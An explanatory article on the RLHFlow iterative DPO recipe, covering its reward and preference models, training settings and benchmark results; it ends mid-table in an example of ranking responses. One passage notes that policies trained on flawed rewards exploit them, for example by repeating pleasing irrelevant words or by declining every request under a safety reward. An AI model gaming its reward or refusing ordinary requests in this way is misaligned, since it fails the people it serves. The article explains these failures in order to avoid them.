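# The RLHFlow online iterative RLHF workflow and its SFR-Iterative-DPO Llama-3 models

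## What is the RLHFlow workflow, and what problem was it built to solve?

The RLHFlow workflow is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that trains a language model on preferences in repeated rounds. In each round, the model generates several responses to each prompt in a batch, a second model scores them, and a training step raises the probability of the best response relative to the worst. Ten researchers, five at Salesforce AI Research and five at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, described the procedure in a paper of 13 May 2024 and put the code online under the name RLHFlow. They applied it to Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had released the month before. Three rounds produced the project's main model, SFR-Iterative-DPO-LLaMA-3-8B-R, which outscored Meta's own chat version of Llama-3-8B on three chat benchmarks.

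The RLHFlow workflow grew out of an earlier theoretical paper. In December 2023, *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analysed RLHF mathematically and derived algorithms from the analysis, including a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that runs in rounds. The paper was later retitled *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* and appeared in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Four of its authors then worked on the May 2024 paper *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which turned this round-based DPO into a recipe with data, code and settings that others could run. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in September 2024.

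### Learning from comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers next train it on prompts paired with good answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model. Dong and colleagues started from Meta's pretrained model and did their own supervised fine-tuning on public instruction data so that the whole process would be reproducible.

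Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires people to write example answers, but people are often better at judging answers than writing them. When Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta built the chat models of *Llama 2* (2023), they collected 27,540 example answers and then found that the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the handwritten ones. They shifted their annotation effort to comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had also used comparisons in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They expected human feedback to help most where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

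To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how people choose. Write $x$ for the prompt and $a^1, a^2$ for two responses. In full generality a labeller prefers $a^1$ with some probability that depends on all three, and nothing rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, rules them out. It gives each response a single number, the reward $r^*(x,a)$, and assumes

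$$\mathbb{P}(a^1 \succ a^2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}, \qquad \text{where } r_i = r^*(x,a^i) \text{ and } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not capture the full complexity of human preference, but most RLHF work relies on it.

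Developers can't observe $r^*$ directly, so they estimate it by fitting a reward model that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score.

### The objective and its exact solution

Simply maximising the reward works badly. Xiong and colleagues point out that the policy (the language model, seen as a rule that gives each response a probability) becomes deterministic, so it returns the top-scoring response every time, with no variety. It also exploits flaws in the reward. A policy that maximises a "safety reward" tends to decline every request, and other policies have learned to repeat pleasing but irrelevant words because a flawed reward model scored them highly.

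The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from the SFT model. With $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_0$ for the SFT model and $d_0$ for the distribution of prompts, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r^*(x,a)] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}$ over the responses that $\pi$ generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\eta$ sets the penalty's weight. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is to limit both drift from the starting model and over-optimisation of a proxy reward (a learned stand-in for human judgement). Bai and colleagues, however, set the coefficient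 to 0.001 and thought they might not need the penalty at all.

This objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Take one prompt and write the reward as $r^* = \eta \log e^{r^*/\eta}$. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$-\eta \sum_a \pi(a|x) \log \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)\, e^{r^*(x,a)/\eta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_{a} \pi_0(a|x)\, e^{r^*(x,a)/\eta}$, turns it into one:

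$$\pi^*(a|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(a|x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r^*(x,a)}{\eta}\Big).$$

The objective for the prompt is then $\eta \log Z(x) - \eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The best policy is the SFT model with its probabilities reweighted according to reward. If one response scores one point higher than another, the reweighting multiplies its probability relative to the other's by $e^{1/\eta}$, which is 2.7 when $\eta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\eta = 0.1$, the value Dong and colleagues used.

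### From the solution to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. The conventional approach leaves the formula aside and searches for a good policy by reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues instead used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

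$$r^*(x,a) = \eta \log \frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)} + \eta \log Z(x).$$

The intractable sum is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for a preferred response $a^w$ and a rejected response $a^l$ to the same prompt. The term $\eta \log Z(x)$ occurs in both rewards, and the subtraction removes it:

$$\mathbb{P}(a^w \succ a^l \mid x) = \sigma\!\Big(\eta \log \frac{\pi^*(a^w|x)}{\pi_0(a^w|x)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi^*(a^l|x)}{\pi_0(a^l|x)}\Big).$$

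*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes explicit that the Bradley-Terry model depends on reward differences. $Z(x)$ cancels only for this reason, and would remain if the model depended on absolute rewards.

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded preferences most probable. Write $h_\theta(x,a) = \log \pi_\theta(a|x) - \log \pi_0(a|x)$ for the log-ratio between the trained policy and the SFT model. On a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ the task is then to minimise

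$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,a^w,a^l) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\!\Big(\eta\,\big[h_\theta(x,a^w) - h_\theta(x,a^l)\big]\Big).$$

When training begins from the SFT model, both log-ratios are zero, so the implied probability for every pair is 50%. To reach 73% on a pair at $\eta = 0.1$, training has to increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of about 22,000. The loss does not determine whether this increase comes from raising the preferred response's probability or lowering the rejected one's.

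DPO and reward-based RLHF therefore share the same optimum, provided that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the policy is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, and the data cover the responses that matter. Theorists still study what happens when such conditions fail, as in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026). The method has spread nonetheless, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes the loss as the foundation of modern preference alignment methods.

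### Why the authors chose DPO over PPO

In 2024 the established alternative was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI and Anthropic had both used. John Schulman and colleagues had introduced it in 2017 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm. In RLHF, PPO samples responses from the policy, scores each with the reward model, subtracts the KL penalty, and adjusts the policy in small steps.

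PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy for the KL penalty, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. If all four have eight billion parameters at two bytes each, the weights take up 64 gigabytes, before counting the gradients and other quantities that training stores. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. The RLHFlow procedure also uses a reward model, but to rank finished responses, so the reward model doesn't have to be in memory during the training step.

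The other complaint about PPO was that it is hard to tune. Results depend on hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses by hand, such as the learning rate) and on small details of the code, and every trial on a large language model costs money. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey from the month before the workflow paper, describes RLHF training as unstable and highly sensitive to hyperparameters. On the Hugging Face page for *Llama-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-R*, Salesforce calls its recipe "much cheaper and simpler to train and tune" than PPO-based ones.

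These arguments are about resources. Dong and colleagues left PPO to future research, so they had no PPO run of their own to compare with DPO, and they noted that PPO could replace DPO in the same loop. They also observed that the strongest open models on the public leaderboards mostly used DPO, which shows that DPO was practical for groups with modest budgets, but not that PPO would have done worse if the same groups had used it.

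### Offline data and distribution shift

DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues presented it, is offline, meaning that it uses a dataset of comparisons collected before training starts. The responses may come from the SFT model, other open models or a commercial one. Online training samples new responses from the policy as the policy changes, and obtains new preference labels for them.

One argument for online data is that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy is trained against it. The reward model learns from an early policy's responses, most of them mediocre, so it scores mediocre responses accurately. Training then pushes the policy towards responses with higher scores than the reward model has seen, where its errors are largest. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model, which they call a preference model, to each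 half. They trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the model used for training giving the higher scores. They warned that the two models could make the same mistakes, in which case the test would understate the problem.

DPO has the same difficulty, even though it has no explicit reward model. Its loss depends only on the probabilities the policy assigns to responses in the dataset, so two policies that agree on those responses have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Because probabilities must sum to one, when training lowers the total probability of the recorded responses, it must raise the probability of responses that no one has judged. Xiong and colleagues conclude that plain DPO needs data covering the whole space of prompts and responses to guarantee that it reaches $\pi^*$,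 and no finite dataset comes close to that coverage.

Dong and colleagues use a plot by Bai and colleagues of reward against the square root of the KL divergence to estimate how far a policy moves during RLHF. They infer that a response from the trained policy is on average more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times as probable as it was under the starting model, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 25. They also consider a hypothetical case in which Google's Gemma-7B-it writes the training responses for the smaller Gemma-2B-it. On 15,000 prompts, they measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two models.

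Both numbers make the difference in behaviour look more extreme than it is. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences compound. A policy that makes each token about 10% more probable makes a 250-token response about $e^{25}$ times more probable. The Gemma figure also compares two separately trained models of different sizes, so it is more relevant to training on another model's responses than to how far one model drifts during its own training. The coverage problem is still real, because the trained policy can routinely produce responses that the SFT model would almost never have produced. A dataset sampled beforehand contains few direct examples of these responses, so training on it has to rely on generalisation.

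### What was missing in early 2024

Large companies had already addressed the problem by collecting data in rounds. In Anthropic's work behind the early Claude models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policy. Roughly every week, they mixed the new comparisons with the older data and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data diverse.

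Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models had also been trained with about 20% more data and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of the original kind and another using a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the original models, from models that generated several responses and kept the best-scoring one, and from the online rounds. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers still preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that fresher data help, although only a third of the mixture came from the online rounds.

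Meta did something similar on a larger scale. Touvron and colleagues collected comparisons in weekly batches, over 1.4 million in total, and trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model. They wanted new comparisons before each version because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those in its training data. Up to the fourth version, they sampled several responses per prompt and fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward, without using PPO. They trained the third version only on samples from the second, and it got worse at some things, such as rhyming in poems. They fixed this by bringing back the best samples from all earlier rounds.

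Outsiders could not repeat either Meta's or Anthropic's project. Meta released the Llama 2 weights but not its comparison data. Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons, and RLHFlow later trained on them, but a published dataset is by nature offline. Repeating the loop requires people to judge each new policy's responses, week after week, and open projects could not pay for that.

Open projects already had offline DPO. The best-known example was Zephyr, which Lewis Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face released in 2023 with a full public recipe for training on a fixed preference dataset. Dong and colleagues praised it and described it as an efficient form of distillation, which passes the abilities of stronger models to a smaller one. Some groups outside the large laboratories had also trained models in rounds. Snorkel AI had aligned a Mistral model that way, using preferences from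 a ranking model of only 0.4 billion parameters, and other groups had published variants of iterative DPO. But Dong and colleagues thought nobody had given the open-source community a detailed, easily reproduced recipe for the whole online process.

Dong and colleagues replaced crowdworkers with a reward model in every round to avoid the cost of human judgement, as Snorkel AI had done. They trained the reward model on public preference datasets. The procedure is therefore online in a narrower sense than Anthropic's or Meta's. Each round uses new responses, which addresses DPO's coverage problem, but no person judges them, and the reward model stays the same throughout. If its scores become inaccurate on the better responses of later rounds, nothing in the loop corrects them. Dong and colleagues still expected this to work because they conjectured that models that judge responses usually generalise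 better than models that write them.

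## How are the reward model and the preference model trained?

A trained model, rather than a person, evaluates responses in the RLHFlow loop, so the policy can only learn preferences that the model already captures. Dong and colleagues trained two models for this purpose: a reward model, which scores one response at a time, and a preference model, which takes two responses together and estimates the probability that the first is better. They trained both on the same public comparisons, starting from the same Meta model.

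### The preference data

The training data combine ten public datasets. Dong and colleagues give these sizes after filtering:

| Dataset | Material | Annotator | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with an early 52-billion-parameter Claude model | Human | 115,396 |
| SHP | Reddit posts from 18 forums, each with two competing comments | Human | 93,301 |
| HelpSteer | Responses with 0-to-4 ratings on five attributes | Human | 37,131 |
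| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Answers compared for helpfulness and safety | Human | 26,874 |
| UltraFeedback | Four models' answers to each of 64,000 varied prompts | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
| UltraInteract | Step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems | GPT-4 | 161,927 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Programming tasks | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 |
| Capybara | Multi-turn dialogues | GPT-4 | 14,811 |
| OpenOrca | Single instructions | GPT-4 | 6,926 |
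| Argilla-Math | Mathematics problems | GPT-4 | 2,418 |
| **Total** | | | **848,965** |

People wrote the responses in only one of the ten datasets, SHP, while language models wrote those in the other nine. SHP's labels come from Reddit votes. Dong and colleagues kept a pair only if one comment's score was more than twice the other's, and they kept at most five pairs per post.

Several datasets have more than two responses per prompt, and four responses give six possible pairs. Dong and colleagues used every pair except ties, so UltraFeedback supplies about 19% of the prompts but 40% of the pairs. In an earlier experiment that supported this choice, Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024) trained two reward models from Google's small Gemma-2B-it. One used a single pair per prompt for most datasets (about 250,000 pairs), and the other used many more of the possible pairs (about 530,000). The larger set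 gave higher accuracy in all four categories of their test, by two to six percentage points.

Dong and colleagues filtered out roughly 10% of the data. They deleted meaningless samples, conversations with empty turns, and pairs whose label contradicted other information in the dataset. Where a dataset had numerical ratings, they also dropped pairs in which the two responses had similar ratings, because those labels are often noise. The training data therefore contains few close comparisons. That probably matters less here than elsewhere, since the RLHFlow loop uses the models to pick the best and worst of several responses, not to rank near-equals.

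Dong and colleagues describe two data mixtures. MIX1 combines HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and an older dataset of human judgements on summaries. It resembles the data used to train UltraRM-13B, a 13-billion-parameter reward model that the UltraFeedback team released in 2023. MIX2 is the full set of ten datasets, which leaves out the summary data and adds data on mathematics, code and safety. The project trained its own Llama-3 reward and preference models on MIX2.

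### How much of the data comes from GPT models

In total, the table lists 272,702 human-labelled pairs and 576,263 pairs (68%) with a GPT model as the annotator. The true share of GPT judgements may be lower. Dong and colleagues list GPT-4 as UltraInteract's annotator but describe its pairs as correct and incorrect solutions or steps, and correctness can often be checked against a known answer. If UltraInteract's pairs are not counted as GPT-labelled, the share falls to 49%.

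On the main model's Hugging Face page, Salesforce states that it trained the model on open datasets "without any additional human-/GPT4-labeling". Salesforce and its partners paid for no new labels, either to train the reward and preference models or to rank responses during the three rounds. GPT-4 still influenced the model, because it had labeled more than half a million of the comparisons used to train the reward and preference models before the project began. GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two of the three chat benchmarks on which the project reports its main results.

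### Training the reward model

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, processes a text into a list of 4,096 numbers at each position. Its last layer normally converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, Dong and colleagues replaced this layer with a linear head, which multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. The output is one number, $r_\theta(x,a)$, for the whole prompt and response. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

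$$L_{\mathrm{RM}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,a^w,a^l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a^w) - r_\theta(x,a^l)\big).$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the preferred response is Canberra and the rejected one is Sydney. If the model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The implied probability that Canberra is preferred is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$, and the loss is $-\log 0.82 = 0.20$. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The gradient, which sets how strongly training pushes the two scores apart, has size 0.18 when the pair is ranked correctly and 0.82 when it is ranked incorrectly. In this example, the incorrect ranking therefore changes the model about four and a half times as much as the correct one.

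Dong and colleagues trained for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, in batches of 512 pairs, which is about 1,660 updates for a dataset of 849,000 pairs. The learning rate rose to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ over the first 3% of steps and then declined along a cosine curve. Training for a single epoch is the usual precaution against memorising the training pairs. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) later trained 120 reward models with varied settings and found that a second epoch sometimes helped, so stopping after one may have slightly reduced accuracy.

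The choice of starting model matters more. Projects usually start the reward model from their own SFT model. Dong and colleagues used Meta's chat model instead because it was the only suitable one they had at the time. The page for the released reward model, sfairXC's *FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1* (2024), ranks it as the best open reward model as of 20 April, two days after Meta released Llama 3.

The policy starts from a fine-tuning run that anyone can repeat, but the reward model starts from a model that Meta had already trained on preferences, using data it did not publish. This weakens the project's claim to openness. Results from Malik and colleagues suggest how much the starting model could matter. They trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from three related Llama 3.1 models, and measured accuracy on their own benchmark. The best reward model built on the pretrained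 model scored 64.9, the best built on an openly documented SFT model scored 68.2, and the best built on Meta's chat model scored 72.8. The Llama 3 models are a generation older, but some of the RLHFlow reward model's accuracy probably comes from Meta's private work.

### Training the preference model

The preference model keeps the original last layer and still predicts tokens. Dong and colleagues turned each comparison into a short instruction task. The input contains the prompt, marked as context, followed by two responses marked A and B. The correct output is the letter of the better response. RLHFlow credits this format to a 2023 Google paper on SLiC-HF, another method for learning from comparisons.

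A model trained this way can develop position bias, a habit of favouring whichever response comes first. Dong and colleagues randomised the order in the training data to discourage it. The code that RLHFlow published with the model adds a second safeguard by running each comparison in both orders. In each run it takes the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ that the model assigns to the two letters and computes

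$$\hat{\mathbb{P}}(\text{A is better}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

The division removes any probability the model gives to tokens other than A and B. In the Australian example, suppose the model gives $p_A = 0.84$ and $p_B = 0.12$ when Canberra is in position A. Canberra's chance of being better is then $0.84/0.96$, or 87.5%. With the order reversed, the model gives $p_A = 0.30$ and $p_B = 0.60$, so Canberra's chance is $0.60/0.90$, or 66.7%. The average is 77%. The 21-point gap between the two runs is position bias, and averaging stops it from favouring either response.

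Training again took one epoch, this time with a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Dong and colleagues packed the examples end to end into blocks of 3,072 tokens and used 128 blocks per batch.

The preference model is more flexible than the reward model because it does not have to place every response on one scale. It could in principle represent cyclic preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. It can also compare two solutions line by line. However, it needs a separate run for every comparison, which is one reason the training loop ranks responses with the reward model alone.

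### Results on RewardBench

Dong and colleagues tested both models on *RewardBench* (2024), the first public benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt with a better and a worse response, and a model is correct if it prefers the better one, so guessing scores 50%. The Chat category has ordinary conversations, with many pairs drawn from existing chat benchmarks. Chat Hard includes adversarial pairs in which the worse response looks attractive. Safety tests whether a model prefers refusals where they are appropriate and help where they are not. Reasoning includes pairs of correct and buggy programs.

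The first two rows below come from Dong and colleagues. The last two are leaderboard scores listed in the project's code repository, *RLHF Reward Modeling*.

| Judge | Starting model | Data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | Llama-2-13B | MIX1 | 96.4 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 62.4 |
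| Reward model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MIX2 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Preference model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MIX2 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

Published scores for the same models vary slightly. An earlier version of the workflow paper reports reasoning scores of 87.8 for the reward model and 94.9 for the preference model, and sfairXC reports 88.3 for the reward model. These differences don't change the ranking.

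The first row shows Meta's chat model picking the better response without any preference training. On Chat Hard it did worse than chance, picking the attractive wrong answer more often than the right one. Training on MIX2 raised its accuracy by about 21 points on Chat Hard and by at least 13 points on safety and reasoning.

The reward model and the preference model score almost the same except on reasoning, where the preference model leads by eight points. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma-2B-it. There, the preference model scored 80.7 on reasoning and the reward model scored 74.2, while their other scores differed by less than two points. The preference model may detect errors more easily because it receives both solutions at once, but the two models also had different learning rates and batch sizes, and no experiment isolates the cause.

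UltraRM-13B scores much lower than the project's reward model on safety (55.0 against 87.8) and reasoning (62.4 against 86.4). Dong and colleagues attribute this largely to their additional safety and reasoning data, though they mention that their starting model was also stronger. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations because the two reward models differ in both respects. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted without any preference training, beats UltraRM-13B by 16 points on safety and 11 on reasoning, which suggests that the starting model matters a good deal.

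Other runs come closer to separating the effect of the data from that of the starting model. Xiong, Dong and Yang kept Gemma-2B-it fixed and added 30,000 safety pairs to their larger mixture. Accuracy on safety rose from 45% to 80%, while the other categories moved by a point at most. A version with 150,000 safety pairs also reached 80% on safety, but its reasoning accuracy was only 70%, down from 82%, so they warned against letting safety data dominate. Dong and colleagues trained two reward models on MIX2 from different starting models. Moving from Gemma-2B-it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised Chat Hard from 40.8 to 65.0, but safety only from 81.2 to 87.7. Most of a reward model's accuracy on safety therefore seems to come from a modest amount of the right data, while its ability to reject attractive wrong answers seems to depend much more on the starting model.

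### ArmoRM

When a reward model gives a response a single high score, the developer can't see whether the score reflects accuracy, politeness or length. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) addresses this problem with ArmoRM, a successor to the project's reward model that came too late to be used in training the main model.

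ArmoRM starts from the finished reward model and freezes everything except the last layer. A new linear layer predicts 19 ratings instead of one score, including helpfulness, correctness, truthfulness, code readability and safety. It is trained on the original numerical ratings, which are lost when the data is converted into pairs. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, although the first difference is four times as large. Wang and colleagues took the ratings from eight datasets and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. Because only a linear layer needed fitting, the training could run on a CPU.

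A small second network, the gate, then decides how much each rating counts. It reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights $g_i(x)$ that are never negative and add up to one. For a mathematics problem it can put most of the weight on correctness, and for a dangerous request on safety. The final score is

$$R(x,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,a) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,a)\big).$$

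The subtraction is there because most of the ratings rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with the verbosity rating on UltraFeedback. They trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets, using one GPU.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on and 85.7 for the preference model. This was close to the 89.3 scored at the time by an Nvidia reward model with 340 billion parameters. Compared with the original reward model, ArmoRM raised the Chat Hard score from 65.1 to 76.8 and the reasoning score from 86.4 to 97.3. Wang and colleagues credit the design, but they did not test the new design with the old data, and ArmoRM's training included datasets that the original reward model had not seen, such as 80,000 pairs of mathematical reasoning steps.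 Because ArmoRM kept the original model's layers frozen, the results do show that those layers already contained information that the original model's single score was not using well.

Researchers have kept using ArmoRM. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines pairs of its ratings to simulate users with different priorities. *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far into a reward model the score gap between two responses reaches half its final size. In a conventional reward model, the gap reached that point about 90% of the way through the network for every kind of comparison. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier on average, and the depth varied widely from pair to pair, which the paper attributes to the gate.

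### Newer benchmarks

RewardBench soon became too easy to separate the best models, and by October 2024 the top score had reached 94.1. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has one correct response and three wrong ones for most prompts, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues wrote or collected its 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. They also added tests of whether responses are factually accurate and follow precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses both benchmarks.

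The RLHFlow reward model is dated by current standards. None of RLHFlow's three judge models is among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, which score from 72.5 to 84.1. The best of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is no larger than RLHFlow's, so better data and training have improved reward models without making them larger.

A newer judge would not necessarily have produced a much better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same SFT model with PPO. Among nine that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts, extra accuracy above a fairly low threshold made little difference. Their benchmark scores ranged from 50 to 69, but the resulting policies all averaged between 59.5 and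 60.7 on a set of standard tasks, up from 54.1 before training.

A reward model's lineage mattered more than its benchmark score. The three reward models that Malik and colleagues built on Meta's chat model had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. RLHFlow has almost the same mismatch, since its reward model descends from Meta's chat model and its policy from the project's own SFT model. However, the RLHFlow loop uses rewards to choose among finished responses, which is closer to best-of-n sampling (generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward), and the reward models built on Meta's chat model did best in that test. Dong and colleagues did not train a reward model from their own SFT model, so it is unknown whether the mismatch hurt their results.

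## What happens in each round of training?

Each round turns a batch of prompts into preference pairs and trains the policy on those pairs. The first round starts from the SFT model because it needs a policy that can already answer questions.

### The SFT model

Dong and colleagues used nine public instruction datasets for supervised fine-tuning. ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct, SlimOrca, GPT4-LLM and GPTeacher cover general questions and conversation. MathInstruct and OrcaMath cover mathematics, and Magicoder-Evol-Instruct covers programming. UltraInteract covers multi-step reasoning and also supplied comparisons for the reward model.

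Much of this text came from OpenAI's models. ShareGPT consists of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 wrote the answers in SlimOrca and GPT4-LLM. The policy therefore learned to imitate GPT models before preference training, and then learned from a reward model trained partly on GPT-4's judgements.

Dong and colleagues packed the example conversations end to end into blocks of 8,192 tokens, because the conversations differ greatly in length and padding the short ones to match the longest would waste computation. Each batch has 32 blocks, so each update uses up to 262,144 tokens. They made one pass through the data.

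Salesforce later released the SFT model, and the model's Hugging Face page, *LLaMA-3-8B-SFR-SFT-R*, identifies it as the one used to train the main model. The SFT model generates the responses in the first round and is the reference policy $\pi_0$ in the DPO loss in all three rounds.

The DPO step is a much gentler form of training than supervised fine-tuning. These are the settings that Dong and colleagues give for each:

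| Setting | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, each round |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretrained Llama-3-8B | SFT model, then the previous round's policy |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 |
| Peak learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Batch | 32 blocks of 8,192 tokens | 128 preference pairs |
| KL coefficient $\eta$ | none | 0.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both use the same learning rate schedule as the reward model's training. The peak learning rate for DPO is one-fortieth of the peak for supervised fine-tuning.

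### The prompts

Each round needs only prompts, since the policy writes the answers itself. Dong and colleagues took prompts from six public datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, OpenOrca, UltraInteract, Capybara and DIBT-10K, a set of about 10,000 prompts with quality ratings. RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* collection on Hugging Face contains the full set of 179,000 prompts. The training used 60,000 of them, split into three sets of 20,000, so each round had new prompts.

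Five of the six sources, all but DIBT-10K, also supplied comparisons for training the reward model. The reward model was therefore trained on similar prompts, and probably on some of the same ones, though with other models' responses. That should make its scores more reliable here than on unfamiliar material. The project's results are therefore weaker evidence of how the recipe would work on prompts from domains missing from the reward model's training data, such as legal drafting or a language other than English.

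### Generating the responses

The policy now writes several responses to each prompt. They differ because the program draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the policy gives token $i$ probability $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$, these are the policy's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the more likely tokens. A token that is three times as probable as another at $T = 1$ is 4.8 times as probable at $T = 0.7$.

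Dong and colleagues list the temperature as "1.0/0.7" and don't explain how they divided the samples between the two values. They used neither top-k nor top-p sampling, two common methods that exclude improbable tokens. Without them, the policy can occasionally write an odd or poor response, which is useful here because the DPO step needs worse responses to train against.

Each round produced 160,000 responses, eight for each of 20,000 prompts. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, so a round produced at most 328 million tokens. To generate them quickly, Dong and colleagues used vLLM, an open-source program that processes many prompts in parallel.

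### Choosing the pair

The reward model then scores every response, and the highest and lowest scores decide the pair:

$$a^w = \arg\max_{i} r(x, a_i), \qquad a^l = \arg\min_{i} r(x, a_i).$$

Suppose the prompt is "How do I remove limescale from a kettle?" and the policy writes eight responses. The rewards below are invented.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Vinegar and water, with instructions to boil, soak and rinse | 1.9 |
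| 2. Explanation that limescale is harmless, with no method | −0.4 |
| 3. Lemon juice, with no quantities | 0.7 |
| 4. Vinegar or citric acid, with quantities and a rinsing step | 2.6 |
| 5. Citric acid, with quantities | 1.5 |
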